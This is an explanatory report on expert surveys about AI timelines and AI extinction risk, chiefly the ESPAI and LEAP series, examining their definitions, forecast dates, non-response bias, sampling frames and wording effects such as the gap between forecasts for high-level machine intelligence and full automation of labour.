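# Expert surveys on AI timelines and AI risk: how reliable they are and how to weigh them against other forecasts

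## What do the surveys ask, and what have they found?

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence, people who build or study AI estimate when machines will reach stated levels of ability and how good or bad the consequences will be. Pollsters have asked computer scientists such questions since at least 1972. The surveys grew much larger after 2016, and one in 2023 drew 2,778 replies.

Most of the figures now cited come from two survey series. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a mass poll of people who publish at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to test them, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a fixed group that answers new questions every month. The latest ESPAI round gives a 50% chance that machines will outdo people at every task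 by 2042. LEAP's experts give a median year of 2050 for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the common name for AI that can do most of what people can do. These dates are answers to rather different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show a mild disagreement about one event.

### Turning a belief into numbers

A probabilistic forecast attaches a chance to each date, which shows how sure the forecaster is. A single-date forecast such as "machines will match people in 2045" leaves that out and will almost certainly be wrong by some years. Surveys usually ask each respondent for three points. For example, someone might give a 10% chance that machines reach the milestone within 5 years, 50% within 25 years and 90% within 70. Those points fix the rough shape of a rising curve, which an analyst can use to estimate the chance for other dates. This respondent would presumably accept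 about 25% for the first dozen years.

In its timing questions, AI Impacts gives half of its respondents probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead, in the question on human-level machines) and asks for the probabilities. Both versions produce three pairs of a year and a probability for each person. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs and average the curves. Journalists quote the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

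A 50% year is the year by which researchers think an event is as likely to have happened as not, though it is easily misread as the date they expect it. In 2023 the averaged answers gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2027 and the much-quoted 50% chance by 2047. For anyone whose main worry is being caught unprepared, the 10% year is probably the better starting point.

### What would make a forecast good

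A single probability can hardly ever be proved wrong. If someone gives human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and they don't arrive, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. Judging forecasters takes many forecasts, and the most basic test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen.

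Calibration alone is cheap, though. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anybody. The Brier score catches this. It takes the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

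Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 20% of days, scores (0.2 × 0.64) + (0.8 × 0.04) = 0.16. A colleague who says 60% before wet days and 10% before dry days scores 0.04. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Superforecasters are people selected by researchers for their unusually accurate past forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first of them in a tournament that began in 2011 with funding from US intelligence. Most of its questions concerned geopolitical events a few months away. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to forecasting technology decades ahead, or how useful technical knowledge is without forecasting skill.

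No one can yet score the accuracy of a forecast about 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the most important limit of expert surveys is that experts "necessarily lack track records on AGI prediction specifically". Superforecasters lack one too. The available evidence is indirect: how well the same people forecast questions that resolve sooner, whether their answers are consistent, and how accurate earlier surveys were.

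### How ESPAI works

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team builds its sampling frame, the list of people it can invite, from publication records. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so in the first two rounds the team invited people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious. From 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

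For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the team collected about 21,800 names of people who had published at the six venues the year before and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those with working addresses took part. The team put the median time needed at 16 minutes and paid each respondent $50, or gave an equivalent amount to charity. It first tested the payment by offering it to one of two small pilot groups, and extended the offer to everyone after that group replied at a substantially higher rate.

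Each respondent sees only some of the questions, which software assigns at random, so the total of 2,778 respondents falls to 1,714 for the main timing question and about 250 for each of the narrower ones. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, though critics have sometimes taken the smaller numbers as a sign that people skipped questions. In *FAQ* (2025), her reply to common complaints about the method, Grace writes that each smaller group is still an unbiased sample of all respondents because chance alone decides who sees which question. Her team also tested the questions beforehand on people who explained their thinking aloud as they answered.

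The main timing question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They should also consider "feasibility, not adoption", and assume that human scientific work continues "without major negative disruption".

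"Every task" includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, so HLMI requires robots as well as software. Because the tasks only have to be feasible for machines, HLMI could arrive while most people still have their jobs. The last assumption also excludes wars, collapses and similar disasters, at least those bad enough to halt research. HLMI dates are therefore forecasts for a world where no such disaster happens first, and a forecast for the actual world should be somewhat later.

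Another randomly chosen group answers a question about full automation of labour, or FAOL. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. Before giving a date, these respondents estimate when machines could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. In 2023 the 50% year for FAOL was 2116, about seventy years after the one for HLMI, even though the two sound nearly the same.

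The questionnaire also includes 39 narrower tasks, among them folding laundry, writing a bestseller and building a website that takes payments. A task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in under a year. Other questions cover social harms such as disinformation, and whether AI could speed up technological progress tenfold within five years of HLMI (the median answer was "even chance"). The questionnaire also covers the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, which the median respondent in 2023 put at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

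### How LEAP works

FRI started LEAP in the summer of 2025. According to its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the monthly surveys are meant to map and quantify the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The expert panel also includes policy researchers and AI industry leaders, and a group of superforecasters answers the same questions.

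The main advantage of a fixed panel is that changes in the average can be traced to people changing their minds rather than to new people joining. In its eighth wave, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from its first wave about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a numbered scale on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the responses of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

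ESPAI keeps its wording almost unchanged between rounds but draws a new sample each time, and in 2023 it tripled the number of venues it drew from, which makes the rounds harder to compare. Grace and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. One strength of ESPAI is its open rule for inviting people. Anyone who published at a selected venue in the relevant year qualifies, whereas the LEAP organisers have to decide who counts as a leading expert.

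LEAP also includes questions with short deadlines. In wave 8, FRI asked for the length of the longest software task that AI systems would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Researchers can score answers to such questions within months, using a Brier score or a similar measure, whereas most of ESPAI's questions will take years or decades to resolve.

### The dates since 1972

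The oldest poll in the table below dates from 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level. Almost all thought it was at least twenty years away. Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom polled several groups of AI researchers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a less demanding standard than HLMI. Respondents gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018.

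| When asked | Survey | Who answered | What had to arrive | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | No single date; answers split roughly between 20, 50 and more than 50 years |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 AI researchers | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | ESPAI | 352 authors | HLMI | 2061 |
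| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 authors | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | 738 authors | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | ESPAI | 2,778 authors | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | ESPAI | 1,580 authors | HLMI | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP wave 8 | Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
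| April–May 2026 | LEAP wave 8 | Superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |

The figures for authors and researchers count everyone who took part, but fewer people answered the timing question. The date from the 2022 survey also appears in print as 2059. According to a footnote in the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year.

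In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, almost unchanged, as expected if researchers had a settled view and no news had altered it. If they had instead kept predicting the same wait, the date would have moved six years later. The next round brought the date forward by 13 years, to 2047, and the December 2024 round by 5 more, to 2042. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Of that 27-year drop, 8 years came from the passage of time and 19 from a change of opinion.

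OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds may explain the drop, but the surveys cannot confirm this because nobody asked respondents why they answered as they did. Respondents revised their forecasts for specific tasks much less than their forecasts for the distant future. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved earlier by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks for which they make the comparison had moved later. The smaller shift for tasks is unsurprising, since a task that people expect within five or ten years has less room to move than an event in 2060.

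The 2042 figure reflects what AI authors thought at the end of 2024. AI Impacts collected the answers that December but did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site. The respondents answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, so a survey today could well produce a different figure.

### Why 2050 and 2042 are not rival answers

LEAP's AGI is "a commercially available AI system" that passes two tests. It "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by how people performed in 2025, and it does so "on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform". Running it must cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labour would. (A footnote in the same Forecasting Research Institute post describes AGI differently, as a system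 that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two-part test is the one that goes with the published dates.)

This LEAP target is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects. It excludes manual work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and allows it to cost well above a human wage, whereas HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything. The LEAP target is stricter in two ways, because the system must be on sale, not merely feasible, and more than half of the panel must agree that it has arrived.

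That last condition makes the question a forecast about other people's opinions. Polling the panel can eventually settle it, but the result is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own report on a related question about rapid AI progress by 2030, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The report had given the result as a plain probability. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge that the rapid scenario fits best.

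The AGI dates are also conditional. FRI first asked how likely it is that a majority of panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming this happens, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives an ordinary forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, since the medians of two questions need not belong to the same person, but it is more useful than the conditional date of 2050 alone. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then.

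ESPAI's figure contains no such condition. When a respondent in the 2023 round wrote "never", the analysts entered a date 100 million years away, so these answers lower the averaged curve instead of being excluded from it. ESPAI's 2042 should therefore be compared with LEAP's late 2050s. The LEAP panel had an easier target and more recent information, yet its date is some fifteen years later. The gap between the two groups is real and larger than the headlines suggest. It may reflect the panel's membership (economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists), ESPAI's assumption that science continues undisturbed, or the different ways of combining answers. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

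When AGI is defined loosely, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including kinds of work for which it had no training. Of those who replied, 22.3% said that such a system already exists. The poll is small and comes from a media company, so the percentage deserves little weight.

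None of the people who run these surveys presents the dates as established facts. Grace and colleagues write that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth and call them one piece of a puzzle. Two questions therefore remain about any figure in the table. The first is whether it is a good forecast, meaning that people who answer this way turn out to be right about as often as they claim. The second is how much it should move a reader who already has other evidence, such as the measured pace of AI progress or prediction market prices. The answers can differ, because even an excellent forecast adds little if it only repeats what the reader has already taken into account, while a mediocre one may still teach something to a person who knows nothing else.

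## Who answers, and could those who stay silent change the result?

The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey had chosen to work on AI, had published at one of six venues the year before, and had answered an email that most of their colleagues ignored. Each of these steps could bias the result, and they need different remedies. Reminders and payments can raise the response rate, but they don't add the views of researchers the organisers never invited, or of people who considered a career in AI and decided against it.

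### Choosing to work on AI

People who expect machines to match humans soon have a better reason to go into AI research than people who think the field is stuck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this as a weakness of expert surveys, which may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If so, the dates the surveys report are probably too early.

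The effect of career choice on answers about risk is harder to determine. Some people who worry about AI enter the field to make it safer, while others stay out because they don't want to help build it. Researchers' salaries also depend on the technology, which gives them a motive to think well of it. ESPAI cannot measure any of these effects because it has no answers from people who stayed out of the field.

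Even a 100% response rate would not reduce this problem, which matters a good deal to readers who want to know when HLMI will arrive but not to those who only want to know what AI researchers believe.

### What a 15% response rate leaves open

Of the 18,459 researchers whose addresses worked in 2023, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, down from 17% in 2022. The rate fell to 10% in the December 2024 round, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, according to Portfolio. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580.

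Such rates are ordinary for a large survey of specialists. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and a survey sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited AI researchers in similar ways for a 2025 survey and had a response rate of 4%. But a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't.

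In the 2023 survey, half of those who replied put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Of every 100 researchers invited, 15 replied, so 7.5 gave an answer of at least 5%. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 85 would go as high as 5%, to 92.5%, if all of them would. Narrowing that range requires some assumption about the people who didn't reply.

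A bigger sample would not reduce the uncertainty from non-response. About 2,700 people answered the question on the long-run impact of HLMI, so sampling error for a share of 50% would be only two percentage points either way, while non-response leaves a range 85 points wide. O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than ESPAI, but their response rate was 4%. If half of their respondents gave a particular answer, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

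Both ends of the range are absurd, since they require 85 people out of 100 to agree. It is more useful to ask how much keener to reply the worried researchers must have been. Suppose only 25 of the 100 really hold the view. Since 7.5 of them replied, their response rate was 30%. The other 75 also supplied 7.5 replies, a rate of 10%. For the true share to be a quarter, then, worried researchers must have replied three times as often as everyone else. In general, if a share *s* of respondents holds a view and the true share is *t*:

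Ratio of response rates = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*t*/(1 − *t*)]

| True share giving at least 5% | Their response rate | Everyone else's response rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 40% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| 33% | 22.5% | 11.3% | 2 |
| 25% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 10% | 75% | 8.3% | 9 |

The overall response rate does not appear in the formula, so a threefold gap in response rates turns a true share of 25% into 50% of replies whether 4% or 15% of people reply. A low overall rate matters because it makes such a gap possible. If 60% had replied and half of them had given at least 5%, then 30 of every 100 people surveyed would have given that answer, and the true share could not be 25%.

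### Evidence about the people who did not reply

Worries about AI could hardly make researchers more likely to reply unless they knew the survey was about those worries. The invitation did not mention risk, but it gave some clues. It linked to earlier, widely publicised rounds and named some of the organisers and their institutions. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, which gave her a rough idea of how much such clues matter. All versions had similar response rates, of 8–9% before reminders. She varied other parts of the email at the same time, and does not claim that this was a careful experiment.

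For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues also took random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and looked up their gender, region, citations, employer and the year they started their PhD. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84%.

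A low response rate in one group biases the results only if that group also holds different opinions. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability, 5%, for extinction or a similar outcome. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers.

The figures for Asia do point to a bias. Respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and reported where they had studied. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, they would be about 46% of the people invited. Weighting their answers to match would bring the HLMI date forward by a little under a year and raise the risk figures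 slightly. Correcting the bias would therefore make the forecasts slightly more extreme, contrary to the suspicion that ESPAI exaggerates.

These comparisons cover only public traits, such as employer and citation count. Two professors who match on both may disagree completely about whether AI endangers anyone, and no public record shows what the non-respondents think about that.

The most useful evidence comes from respondents without a strong interest in the subject. Grace's team asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the topic had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal". The headline figure would therefore be the same without campaigners.

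People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a higher median, 9%. More thought may lead to more concern, but Grace and colleagues note that concerned people also think about the subject more. In their appendix, 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than 10% on extremely bad outcomes, against 34% of those who had thought little. This comparison is best ignored, because another table gives people who had thought more a median of only 5% on the same question. If both tables describe the same people, one must be wrong, since the first implies a median above 10%.

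### Researchers who refuse on principle

Setting the enthusiasts aside does not correct for sceptics who refused to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Whether or not his complaint about the wording is fair, he refused because of his opinion, which is how non-response bias arises. If many sceptics did the same, the survey over-represents people who worry about AI risk.

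The 2023 records limit how many people can have looked at the questions and left. Such people would usually be recorded as having opened the survey without answering, and 492 people were. They could see at most three pages, and only the last mentioned extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. Even if all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 50% to 42% of those who opened the survey.

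People who started the survey but didn't finish could change the result even less, since 95% of those who began reached the end. Grace works through a worst case in which the missing 5%, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question, were the least worried of all, and the median stays at 5%. The 2022 survey is weaker on this point because only 73% finished it. If everyone who dropped out was unworried, a concern shared by half of the finishers would be shared by just 36% of those who started.

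That leaves researchers who recognised the survey and never opened it. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link through which they could explain themselves. Twelve people used it, and two of them said they stayed out partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One feared that it would help people who want to slow AI down, the other that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers are too few to represent nearly 18,000 non-respondents. But if a sixth of all non-respondents did stay away for such reasons, they would make up about 14% of everyone invited at the 2023 response rate. If all of them would have answered below 5% and everyone else resembles the respondents, the true share is 43%.

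A threefold gap in response rates therefore looks unlikely. It would be nearly twice as wide as any that Grace and colleagues found between the groups they could check, and recipients' decisions to respond would have to depend on an opinion that most had no reason to think relevant when the email arrived. A ratio of 1.5 is much harder to rule out, and it would put the true share at 40%. "About half of AI researchers" is a fair summary if readers understand that the true share could be about ten points lower. The old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction can be rejected whatever the nonrespondents think, because roughly 1,400 published researchers gave extinction at least a 5% chance.

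Grace suggests a better test: offer some people much more than $50 and see how the results change. If the extra respondents answered like the others, there would be much less reason to worry about the people who still didn't respond.

Nonresponse can more easily distort a comparison between years than the level in any one year. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the response rate fell by a third and the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Many people answer either 5% or 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. Across all three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. A change in who replied could produce that rise even if nobody changed their mind. The response rate of researchers who give at least 10%, relative to that of the others, would only have to rise by a factor of about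 1.2.

### Seniority and funding

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was also invited but did not respond, for a reason unrelated to AI risk. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She said she suspects that the people who do reply are more junior and get less email.

The citation figures support her, but seniority changes the answers less than one might expect. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. Experience makes somewhat more difference. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%, ten points below the overall figure.

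Other critics point to the funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and Scientific American also names Effective Altruism Funds among the backers of AI Impacts. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources, has made AI risk one of its main causes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, says some people in AI think it draws attention away from other problems.

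Grace replied in the same article that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think. In a later answer to critics, she added that such surveys are not hard to fund. Much of the money goes to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias only to bring the bias back to please a funder.

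That is a good answer on the question of who replies. If the funders had any influence, it would more likely show in the choice of questions. The team registered its analysis in advance and published its anonymised data, so outsiders can check the calculations, but they cannot tell from these which questions a different team would have asked.

### Researchers missing from the list

Mitchell also objects that the sampling frame leaves out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Many people who publish there study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and they may well think extinction is less likely. ESPAI provides no evidence either way, but their small numbers limit how much they could change the result. If they made up a tenth of a longer list and none of them gave extinction at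 least a 5% chance, the share of respondents who did would fall from 50% to 45%.

Respondents from the two original conferences and the rest gave 50% dates for HLMI that were about three months apart, though their dates for full automation of labour differed by about six years. All six venues are technical, so this comparison doesn't show what ethicists would say.

Frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models, now publish less and less at the six venues, and the ESPAI team says their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, as Portfolio reports. Industry researchers invited in 2023 were also less likely to respond. The averages may therefore give the least weight to the people who see new systems first.

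The mix of company and academic researchers who answer probably affects the dates. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. Most expected AI systems to move gradually from assisting with AI development to doing it on their own. They disagreed about what would happen next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth. If the whole field is divided in the same way, a survey list with more company researchers would give earlier dates, but 25 interviews cannot show how much earlier. The identical 5% medians for industry and academia do not rule out this effect, because "industry" includes far more than a few leading laboratories.

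It is unclear whether including company staff would improve the forecast, since they know more but also have more at stake. In an interview with Palisade Research, a non-profit, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade has published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more.

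Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that such views exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

### What other groups answer

The choice of which group to survey can matter more than any likely effect of non-response. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers an audience at Harvard University gave, before the event began, to a question adapted from ESPAI. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including preprints, estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by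 AI, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

| Who answered | How they came to answer | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Published at one of six venues | Extinction or similar, no deadline | Median 5% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Published at one of six venues | Extinction or similar, no deadline | Median 10% |
| Cybernews | Wrote or contributed to AI papers | AI catastrophe this century | More than 40% gave at least 10% |
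| AI safety leaders | Attended the summit and agreed to share answers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Harvard audience | Came to a public event | Extinction or similar, no deadline | Median between 40% and 60% |

The Harvard audience's mean was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the ESPAI respondents who answered the original question in 2023. AI had advanced for more than two years between the polls, the audience chose from probability ranges instead of writing a number, and its question was about "unimpeded" AI advances. But much of the gap probably comes from who attends, because people who go to an event on existential risk have usually already decided that the subject is worth their time.

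The safety leaders were more strongly selected for their views, because someone who thinks that AGI is a century away or will be harmless has little reason to make a career of preventing disaster and would seldom attend such a summit. Their median date for even odds of AGI was 2033, with individual answers from 2027 to 2045. They defined AGI as a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. In December 2024, ESPAI respondents gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour. The safety leaders expect AGI well before either date, though their definition was less demanding and they answered fourteen months later, with more news to go on. We can't tell from these answers whether greater knowledge made the leaders worried or worry led them to learn more.

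Cybernews found a level of concern similar to ESPAI's, where 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more in 2024. Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so a share near 50% could be off by nearly ten points through chance alone. But its respondents expected AGI much sooner than ESPAI's did. According to Playtech, 46.6% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and another 19.4% said three to five years, so the median respondent expected it by about 2031. Much of that gap must come from the Cybernews poll's looser definition of AGI.

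How a question is asked can also make similar people seem to disagree widely. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, judging by its size. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else day to day.

Nearly all these figures may leave out experts who think too little is known to give probabilities. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60–80%, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence for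 it very weak. A further group said far too little is known to make any estimate. People who hold that view have good reason to ignore a survey that asks mostly for probabilities. Almost everyone who starts ESPAI gives numbers, so either few AI researchers hold that view or those who do never start the survey.

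## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

Few researchers are likely to have already estimated the probability of human-level machines by 2045. Most presumably work it out when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, so differently worded questions with the same meaning can produce different numbers. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

ESPAI's organisers test for wording effects by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents, so a large difference between large groups must come from the questions. The biggest difference they have found in forecast dates is several times the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

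### Tasks and occupations

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That includes every task in a surgeon's job, such as examining patients, reading scans, operating and explaining risks to families. The same is true of every other job, so HLMI should bring full automation of labour (FAOL) with it. FAOL could even come slightly earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any job. Yet respondents expect FAOL to come decades after HLMI.

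| ESPAI round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is much smaller at the early end of the curves. In the 2023 survey, the forecast chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and the chance of FAOL reached 10% in 2037, only ten years later. Answers to the two questions can also move in opposite directions over time. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a journalist who saw only the FAOL figures would have reported that researchers were losing confidence in AI.

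Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the gap was still unexplained after the 2024 round, though the team thinks differences in definition and wording may contribute. Their 2024 preprint lists several possible explanations, and the survey's other results allow rough checks on most of them.

Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a great war would therefore be right to give FAOL a later date. Such expectations may explain a few years of the roughly seventy-year gap, but hardly all of it. A smooth curve through the two published points for FAOL in 2023 (10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116) gives a chance of about 17% by 2047, the year in which HLMI reaches 50%. For disruption alone to lower the chance from 50% to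 17%, respondents would have to think it about 66% likely that something will bring science to a halt before 2047.

Another possible explanation is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of office work when they read "task". The FAOL group's examples count against this. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, these AI researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), which are rather like their own. The next most common fields were the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sport and media (39). Building and repair work was not in the top five.

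Respondents may also have imagined machines replacing workers, which would take longer than building machines that could. Both questions include the words "Think feasibility, not adoption", but Grace's team suspects from testing the questions that some people still read FAOL as requiring adoption. People seem to have misread other parts of the questionnaire too. When the team asked how much AI progress would have been lost if inputs such as funding or computing power had been half as large, it received far more answers of 0% and 100% than it expected, and took this as a sign of possible misunderstanding.

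However, asking about jobs does not by itself produce late dates. Müller and Bostrom also asked about professions, and their respondents gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050, though doing "most" professions is much easier than doing all of them.

The order of the questions is the explanation that fits best. Before respondents give a date for FAOL, they estimate when four specific jobs will be automated, then think of the job they expect to be automated last and estimate a date for that too. They can't sensibly expect full automation before that last date, whereas the HLMI group never has to look for the hardest task.

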